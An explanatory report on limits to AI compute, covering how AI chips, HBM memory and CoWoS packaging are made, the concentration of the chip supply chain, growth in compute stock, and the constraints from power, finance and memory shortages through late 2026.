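# Chips and quantum computers as limits on AI compute

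## What AI compute is and how an AI chip is made

AI compute is the calculation used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, or the capacity to do that calculation. Nearly all of it happens on AI chips, which are processors specialised for one kind of arithmetic. Nvidia and a few others design the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, three companies supply their memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. AI developers want more chips than these companies deliver, so growth in the supply helps determine how fast AI advances, who can build it and where. Some people hope that quantum computers, which calculate on a different physical principle, could ease this limit.

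Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might sustain a third of that. At that rate, one H100 would take about 48,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them would take nearly six months.

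Developers use compute to train models, run them for users (inference) and conduct experiments. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a fairly small share of R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at about 10% of spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final run's share of the computation actually performed is probably somewhat higher. Most R&D compute spending still goes to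 experiments, and a company short of chips has to cut back on those as well as on its headline models.

### Why AI needs its own chips

A neural network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers called weights. To process an input, the computer multiplies a list of numbers by one of these tables, adds up the products and uses the sums as the list for the next table. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns requires 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another.

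An ordinary processor (a CPU) is poorly suited to this parallel arithmetic. It has a modest number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions. Nvidia's latest CPU, Vera, has 88 cores. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 896 Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were originally designed to draw images, which also takes a lot of parallel arithmetic. Google designed its TPU for neural networks from the start.

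AI calculations also don't need very precise numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that further reductions can add little more speed.

An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. Nvidia says Rubin can perform up to 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 operations a second, in a 4-bit format and can read up to 22 terabytes a second from its memory. At those rates, it can do more than 2,000 operations for every byte it reads. A model that is writing an answer has to read its weights again for each new word or word fragment, and it often does far fewer operations per byte than that, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of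 memory dies right beside the processor.

Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit ignores memory and networking, so two fleets with the same H100e can perform quite differently on real work. Shipment numbers are also mostly estimates, and the high end of a typical 90% range is about twice the low end.

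### From design to rack

Rubin is a useful example because it is new and its makers have described it in some detail. One package holds two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), with 336 billion transistors between them, and up to 288 gigabytes of HBM.

Making an AI chip starts with design. Nvidia's engineers set targets for speed, power and cost, work out the structure of the circuit, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to produce a set of files containing a drawing of every layer. They have to design for a particular process node, meaning one generation of a factory's manufacturing technology, because the factory's design kit specifies what it can print. Rubin uses a version of TSMC's 3nm process. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy think tank, cites people in the industry who say that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.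 Some companies split the job. Google designs the architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Specialised equipment then turns the files into photomasks, the stencils for each layer. Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines at TSMC deposit a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, project the mask's pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light, develop the coating, and etch away the film wherever the coating has come off. They repeat this process with each mask, taking hundreds of steps to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the number of EUV machines is one of the limits on how many wafers the industry can process.

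Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The estimate is for 2025 chips, and Epoch AI treats it as the middle of an uncertain range, so Rubin's schedule may differ by some weeks.

A finished wafer holds many copies of the same die, and some of them do not work. The share that do is the yield. If defects fall evenly and at random across the wafer, then

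yield ≈ exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Each Rubin die measures around 800 square millimetres, or 8 square centimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 0.1. Then 45% of the dies survive. A die of half the size would survive 67% of the time, and 0.67 × 0.67 is 0.45: doubling the area squares the yield. A wafer has room for about 65 of the large dies, so 29 would work, enough for 14 Rubin GPUs. The same wafer would give about 96 good dies of half the size, or two-thirds more working silicon, partly because small dies fit a round wafer better.

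Real factories get higher yields on large dies than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves other dies clean, and designers include spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. But die area is still expensive, and a lithography machine can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once (the reticle limit). Rubin's dies already fill that area, so Nvidia had to join two of them to make a bigger chip.

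The memory comes from other factories. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States also start from wafers, but they print DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They then run vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, through the dies and stack the dies, 12 high in Rubin's case. The connections take up space, so a given area of silicon holds less memory when it goes into HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compares two SK Hynix products and finds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre in HBM, little more than half the 0.296 in standard DRAM.

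Each stack sits on a base die that handles traffic to and from the processor. TSMC makes this die for SK Hynix's HBM4, the current generation, so TSMC helps make the memory as well. New generations also need lengthy customer testing. SK Hynix supplied samples of the previous version, HBM3E, in August 2023 and took seven months to reach mass production. TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E* predicted that HBM4 would take longer. Manufacturers make the memory and logic dies in parallel, but packaging can't begin until the stacks are ready.

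Packaging joins the parts about 8 weeks before shipment, Epoch AI estimates. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the company places working logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. It then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the outside. Rubin's package covers about four times the reticle limit, compared with 3.3 times for the previous generation, Blackwell, according to Notebookcheck. The same packaging line produces fewer packages when they are larger. Packaging mistakes are also costly because they can ruin working logic dies and the HBM, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Technicians therefore test the dies before packaging and the complete chip afterwards, at extreme temperatures and voltages.

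A packaged chip cannot do anything by itself. Nvidia combines two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU on a board, puts two boards in a tray, and fills a rack with 18 trays, so that 72 GPUs can work as one machine (Nvidia, 2026). Assembling a tray used to take more than an hour and a half, but Nvidia says a design without cables has cut this to about five minutes. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro have assembled much of Nvidia's earlier hardware, and more than 80 companies now work with its rack design.

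Installation takes longer than assembly. The drug maker Eli Lilly's cluster of just over 1,000 Blackwell GPUs was built in four months, which Nvidia presents as fast, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between the sale of a chip and its use by OpenAI. Production takes 16 weeks before that, so a new order would take around half a year to become working compute even if every factory had spare capacity.

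A new design takes far longer. Nvidia's Rubin chips were at TSMC for testing in 2025. Nvidia announced full production in January 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers*, and confirmed in its results of 17 November 2026 that the racks had shipped.

### How few companies do each step

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, compiles market shares for most of these steps. The table combines these shares with Epoch AI's estimates.

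| Step | Leading firms | Share | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | About half of units; over 66% of computing capacity | Cumulative, to late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Design software (EDA) | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | 90% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Chip-making equipment of all kinds | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | 70% together | 2025 | Akimitsu |
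| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication at advanced nodes | TSMC | About 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (Samsung and Micron hold the rest) | About 57% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Design software scores 2,030, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000.

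Nvidia's share of AI chips, in the top row, is the least certain figure. Akimitsu puts it at 86%, and IAPS cites a range of 80 to 95%, both well above Epoch AI's figure. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what each source counts. The IAPS range excludes Google's TPUs because Google rented them out rather than selling them, while Epoch AI includes them. Epoch AI's approach is better for measuring how much compute exists. The shares for TSMC and ASML are less sensitive to such choices, and they matter more for total supply because Nvidia's rivals mostly depend on the same two companies.

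### Quantum computers

An ordinary chip stores bits, each of them 0 or 1, and gains speed by doing more operations at once. A quantum computer stores qubits, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Fully describing n qubits takes 2^n weights, or about 10^15 for 50 qubits. But measuring 50 qubits returns only 50 ordinary bits, so this does not amount to 10^15 parallel calculations. A quantum algorithm has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do that with a large gain in speed only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules. Physical qubits, such as superconducting circuits or single trapped ions, make errors far more often than transistors do. Long calculations therefore need logical qubits, each of which spreads one qubit's worth of information over many physical qubits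 so that the machine can find and correct errors as it runs.

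## How fast AI compute is growing and what limits it

Growth in AI compute can mean growth in the stock, the computing power of all existing chips, or in the flow, the computing power of new chips sold in a given period. Developers train and run their models on the stock, which factories can affect only through the new chips they make.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute was about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, counting every chip sold. About 16 million H100e were in operation if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and the industry added 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. These figures imply sales of around 13 million H100e in 2025 and 5 million in 2024.

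The stock of AI compute grows even when annual sales stay flat. If the industry had sold another 13 million H100e in 2026, with no growth in sales, the stock would have risen from 20 million to 33 million, or by about two-thirds. With sales 2.5 times as high, it would have reached about 53 million. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the stock comes to grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. When sales growth slows, growth in the stock also slows, but later.

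### The growth rate and how analysts estimate it

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

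In January 2026 Epoch AI had published a faster rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1 and a doubling time of seven months. It described this as growth in total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so both numbers measure growth in sales rather than in the installed total. They differ mainly because the January estimate includes the surge of 2023, which makes 2.5 the better number for the recent pace. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 averages about 3.3 a year, though the match is only approximate because Epoch's figure comes from a regression over every quarter.

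Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue among products, then divides each product's revenue by an estimated price per chip. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI products in its 2024 financial year and has said that custom chips bring in about 65 to 70% of its AI revenue. The paper estimates Google's share of that custom-chip revenue and calculates a price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. There was even less data for Amazon, so the paper took the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two large data centres, estimated that these were about half of the total, and arrived at 2.5 million.

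Errors in the estimated price change these counts. If buyers paid 20% less than estimated, the company sold 25% more chips than estimated. The growth rate is more reliable than the level, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. The database also counts chips when the seller delivers them and never subtracts retired ones. Epoch AI considers retirements minor while sales are growing so fast. That is reasonable for now, but retirements would matter more if sales levelled off.

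### More chips and better chips

Growth in total computing power is the growth in the number of chips multiplied by the growth in computing power per chip. The table compares Nvidia's sales in the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, using the quarterly estimates behind Epoch AI's January figure. The die counts assume one logic die in each chip of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and related chips) and two in each Blackwell chip.

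| Nvidia AI chips sold | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
| Logic dies in those chips | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | 1.8 |
| Computing power (H100e) | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9 |
| Estimated spending | $23 billion | $39 billion | 1.7 |
| Rated power of the chips | 0.66 GW | 1.27 GW | 1.9 |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips but almost three times as much compute. Blackwell chips are more powerful partly because they are bigger. Counted in dies, Nvidia used 1.8 times as much silicon, and each die provided about 1.6 times as much computing power on average. Some of the gain per die came from the near end of sales of the H20, a version that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. So more than half of the growth came from extra silicon, which a foundry has to make.

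AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a similar split between chip production (1.65-fold) and chip efficiency (1.35-fold).

Chip shipments can also jump quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, so the average chip was only about a fifth more powerful.

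### Why the unit matters

H100e leaves out memory and networking, so it can be a very misleading measure of a chip's performance. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so it can be faster when a model writes one answer at a time.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend heavily on memory. As an agent works, the model stores intermediate results for all the text so far and rereads them for each new token (a word or word fragment). Large models also have to run on several chips, which exchange results at every layer of the network. A standard H100 server links eight GPUs with fast connections, while Nvidia's newest racks link 72.

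In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (*Our latest work*). Li applied the index to the chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that, in the year to mid-2026, the chip stock's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The difference comes largely from newer chips, and Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

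Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. Large training runs process many tokens at once and reuse each weight many times after reading it, so arithmetic limits them more often, and 2.6 is closer to the relevant growth. For a company that sells access to agents, 4.6 is more informative. Even that growth may not keep up with demand. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

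### The largest data centres and the largest users

The biggest individual sites have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100e at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in late May 2026. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by xAI's parent SpaceX, to reach 1.1 million in July. By November it was calling Colossus 2 the world's largest. Meta's unfinished Hyperion site is projected to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

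The electrical capacity of the largest AI data center doubles about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It grows about 2.3 times a year, while computing power grows about 3.3 times, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much compute as a year before.

The leading developers have also outpaced the industry. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its compute grew about fourfold each year. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

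They can do this because they started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry as a whole, so the limits on total supply would constrain them too.

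### The minimum of several limits

A chip does nothing without electricity, a building with cooling, and someone to pay for it. The compute that the industry can add in a year is therefore limited by whichever of these runs out first:

usable compute = min(chips, electricity, data-centre space, money)

Each quantity here stands for the number of chips it could support. The number of chips is itself a minimum. For a GPU like Rubin, with two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM,

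chip output = min(logic dies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging capacity)

The smallest term sets the limit. Suppose that the industry makes a single kind of GPU and has the following supplies for one year. The amounts are invented, but 2.8 kilowatts (kW) per GPU is realistic, because Nvidia rates its B300 at 1.4 kW and a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

| Input | Supply | GPUs it could support |
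|---|---|---|
| Logic dies (2 per GPU) | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| HBM stacks (8 per GPU) | 8.8 million | 1.1 million |
| Packaging | 0.9 million packages | 0.9 million |
| Electricity (2.8 kW per GPU) | 2.8 GW | 1.0 million |
| Data-centre space | 1.2 million places | 1.2 million |
| Money ($100,000 per GPU, installed) | $130 billion | 1.3 million |

If there is enough packaging capacity for 900,000 GPUs, enough electricity for 1 million and enough memory for 1.1 million, packaging is the limit and 900,000 GPUs go into service. If packaging companies then expand capacity by 50%, to 1.35 million, manufacturers can make 1.1 million GPUs, but there is only enough electricity to run 1 million, and the other 100,000 sit in storage. The 50% expansion in packaging has increased the number of GPUs in service by only 11%. If utilities then supply 50% more power, all 1.1 million GPUs can run,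 and memory becomes the limit, so adding still more electricity would not help.

Real constraints are less rigid than this. Companies can pay for more electricity or replace old chips with new ones that do more computation per watt. Chips and power also have to be in the same place. A company with chips but no powered building can't use them, even if another company has a powered building and no chips. Reports of a chip shortage and a power shortage can therefore both be true at the same time, even when the world has enough of both.

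### Chips or electricity

AI's demand for electricity is large and growing. The Nvidia chips in the earlier table, sold in a single quarter of 2025, need about 2.5 GW of capacity, including the rest of the data centre. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of that year. Worldwide, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 GW, not counting the rest of the data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Better chips help only a little. A B300 uses about 550 watts per H100e and the H100 uses 700, so tripling the compute with B300s would still take more than twice the power.

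A utility can take years to connect a site of this size because the connection may require new lines, transformers and power stations. Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that chip supply was no longer the company's problem. Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. His statement is strong evidence about Microsoft, one of the largest buyers of chips.

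There is also a good case that power in the United States is less of a barrier than people often say, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A B300 costs about $43,000. At 2.8 kW, it accounts for about 24,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost roughly $2,000 at 8 cents each. If the price of electricity doubled, that would add another $2,000 a year, a small price for putting the chip to work sooner.

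AI companies can therefore afford power sources that would be too expensive for most industries. xAI started Colossus 1 with mobile gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. Utilities have to build enough capacity for the few hours when demand is highest, so a data centre that can switch to its own generators or cut its consumption during those hours puts less strain on the grid. Developers have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

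Money does not remove every delay, though. Turbines and transformers have their own waiting lists, and on-site gas plants need permits and often face local opposition.

Rental prices can't show whether chips or power is the tighter limit. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by around 30% in early 2026, but a shortage of either would have that effect. It would be more useful to know whether chips are sitting idle for lack of power or power is going unused for lack of chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 the delay was down to weeks, so chips were not piling up there. Buyers have also kept ordering, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still found that demand for chips exceeded supply. Some buyers may be stockpiling, but that is expensive because better chips arrive every year.

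Chips seem to limit AI compute more than power does worldwide in 2026, though power seems to be the tighter limit at some companies and sites. This is a judgement, because companies do not publish how many chips they have in storage. Within chip production, memory and packaging have been scarcer than logic dies.

### Money

Five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) pay for much of the build-out. Since 2023, their capital expenditure (capex) has grown by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, has grown by about 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that, if these trends continued, the companies' combined capex would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date moves by about a quarter in either direction depending on where the trend starts. Oracle's capex had already exceeded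 its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

Once capex exceeds cash flow, further growth depends on savings or outside investors. If both were $700 billion a year and continued to grow at their previous rates, a year later capex would be $1,190 billion and cash flow $861 billion, so the companies would have to find about $330 billion elsewhere. They can still be profitable, as all five were, because they pay for a data centre when they build it but spread the cost over several years in their accounts.

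The squeeze is clearest at Amazon. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. Yet between January and July, analysts raised their forecasts of AI capex for 2026 from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

Investors have so far filled the gap. Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. Companies are also making more use of large leases, which let them use a data centre without paying for it upfront (FactSet, 2026). Campbell Hutcheson, who studied Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI in August 2026, concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, because its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter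 of 2026. Lenders may be much more cautious with a smaller cloud company that has a few large customers.

The Bank of England has warned that the growing use of debt to pay for AI could add to risks in the financial system, since lenders would share the losses if the profits don't arrive. Some of the financing is also circular. A chip supplier invests in a customer that then buys its chips, so trouble at one company can quickly spread to the other.

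The warning is about financial stability, and it is compatible with Hutcheson's conclusion that money is not the limit today. But money can become the limit much faster than electricity or chips can, because factories and power stations take years to build and then keep working, while investors can change their minds in weeks. If they did, companies would cancel orders, and the industry could have both spare chips and spare power.

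## Memory and packaging shortages

Advanced packaging was the scarcest input to AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer than packaging during 2025 and probably still was in late 2026, although packaging was also in short supply. The memory shortage has made phones and computers more expensive.

### Why HBM takes so much silicon

HBM is a stack of 8 or 12 DRAM dies connected by metal-filled holes that run through them. A stack has far more wires to the processor than ordinary memory does, and they are much shorter, so it can deliver data much faster.

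The holes take up room, so SK Hynix's HBM needs about 1.85 times as much silicon per bit as its standard DRAM, based on SemiAnalysis's comparison of their densities. Stacking adds further losses, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Manufacturers don't publish the chance that a layer works, but if each of 12 layers had a 99% chance, for example, about 89% of stacks (0.99^12) would work, and HBM would need about 2.1 times as much silicon per working bit as standard DRAM.

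A manufacturer that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM loses 10% of its ordinary DRAM output and gains only about half as many bits of HBM.

### Why larger packages use up capacity

CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, joins logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer. TSMC builds the interposers on wafers 300 millimetres across, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. Larger packages mean fewer chips from each wafer. By area alone, a wafer could hold about 25 of Nvidia's Blackwell packages (3.3 times the reticle limit of 26 by 33 millimetres), about 20 Rubin packages (4 times the limit), or about 15 of the largest packages TSMC now produces in volume (5.5 times the limit). The real numbers are lower because rectangular packages leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer.

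Memory is one reason the packages are so big. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each HBM stack, so eight stacks cover about 970 square millimetres, a larger area than a single Rubin logic die.

Making packages larger reduces the number that fit on a wafer much more than it reduces the wafer's total compute. TSMC plans to make 14-reticle packages in 2028. A square one would measure about 110 millimetres on each side, and only three would fit on a wafer, covering about half of it. Each would carry around 10 large compute dies, so a wafer would hold about 30, compared with at most 40 in Rubin packages.

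They are also harder to make. Blackwell needed a more complex version of CoWoS, which had low yields until a change to one of the masks in late 2024. TSMC's yields have since improved a lot and are above 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

### How much of the supply goes into AI chips

No company publishes the share of the world's memory and packaging that goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from chip sales. It started with the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold and added the unsold chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then worked out when factories would have used the parts, about 8 to 16 weeks before shipment. Finally, it multiplied the number of chips by the parts in each one, with an allowance for failures. For packaging, the formula is

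wafers used = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

If a wafer holds 16 packages and 97% of them work, a million chips would use about 64,000 wafers, roughly a month of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI divided the result by an estimate of total supply. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used analysts' year-end figures and assumed that capacity changed at a steady rate between them. It measured HBM supply in dollars, using a statement by the memory maker Micron that the market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked a random value for each input from a plausible range and calculated the shares. Epoch AI reported the median and the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

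The four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic die output. A quarterly version of the study, with different assumptions about lags and stocks, gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. JP Morgan's figure for Google's supplier Broadcom was considerably higher than Epoch AI's for Google, possibly because it included Broadcom's other customers. Nvidia's H20 chip provides a more independent check. When the US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of the cost of an H20's parts and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in other reports.

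A high share does not prove that there was a shortage. HBM has few other uses, so AI chip designers would buy most of it even if there were plenty. The low share for logic is more informative. Most advanced logic wafers went into products such as phones and PCs, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers, while more HBM or packaging required new capacity. (Wafers at the 3nm node have become much scarcer since then.)

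### From packaging to memory

The quarterly estimates show when the constraint moved.

| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. Memory became scarcer because newer chips use much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while the H100 has 80. Nvidia's HBM consumption rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion in a year, while the whole market only doubled. American export controls had freed some memory by cutting off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, but the four designers soon absorbed it.

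The 97% figure for the last quarter is less certain than the annual one, because it depends on how many unfinished chips Nvidia had in stock and how far along they were. But SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all their HBM for the year, which supports the same conclusion.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also estimates what the four designers spent on components.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
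|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Its share of component spending rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, and was 60% for 2025 as a whole.

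AI companies can tolerate much higher memory prices. Assuming HBM costs $15 a gigabyte, the memory in a B300 costs $4,320. Doubling that would add about 10% to the chip's price of around $43,000. Higher prices therefore do little to reduce AI demand, and buyers with thinner margins have to cut back first.

### Packaging and memory in late 2026

Packaging capacity has kept growing quickly, though estimates vary. Benchmarks collected by Epoch AI put TSMC at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected 120,000 to 140,000, plus another 50,000 to 60,000 from other companies. TSMC gives only growth rates. It expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would be about a 19-fold increase.

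The same investors thought packaging supply was about 20% short of demand in June and would be about 10% short by the end of the year. In August, Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said, "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close." He named memory and ABF substrates, the layered bases that packages sit on, as bottlenecks. A month later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as in short supply.

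These accounts are compatible if the shortage is small but unevenly spread, because a 10% gap can be a serious problem for a company that suppliers serve last. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for those two years. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), Nvidia also secured substrates and HBM early, while Google was slower and ran short of materials.

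The memory shortage looks larger. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 big customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity, and expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). It told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. The sold-out claim includes orders it was still negotiating (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*).

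SK Hynix benefits when customers believe that memory is scarce, and customers who expect to get half of what they order may ask for double. Changes that buyers make to their products are better evidence of a shortage. Liu and Liu report in *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* that Nvidia has been testing versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with less memory than it had announced, partly because it may not be able to get enough HBM. Nvidia would be unlikely to weaken its flagship product this way if only packaging were in short supply.

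TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* agrees that memory replaced packaging as the binding constraint in the first half of 2026, but attributes the shortage more to certification than to production. HBM has to pass Nvidia's tests before Nvidia will use it, so a new factory doesn't add to the usable supply until its HBM passes. Certification clearly affects which supplier gets the orders, but it is a less convincing explanation for the overall shortage, because Nvidia had certified all three manufacturers by June and HBM was still scarce.

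### Phones and computers

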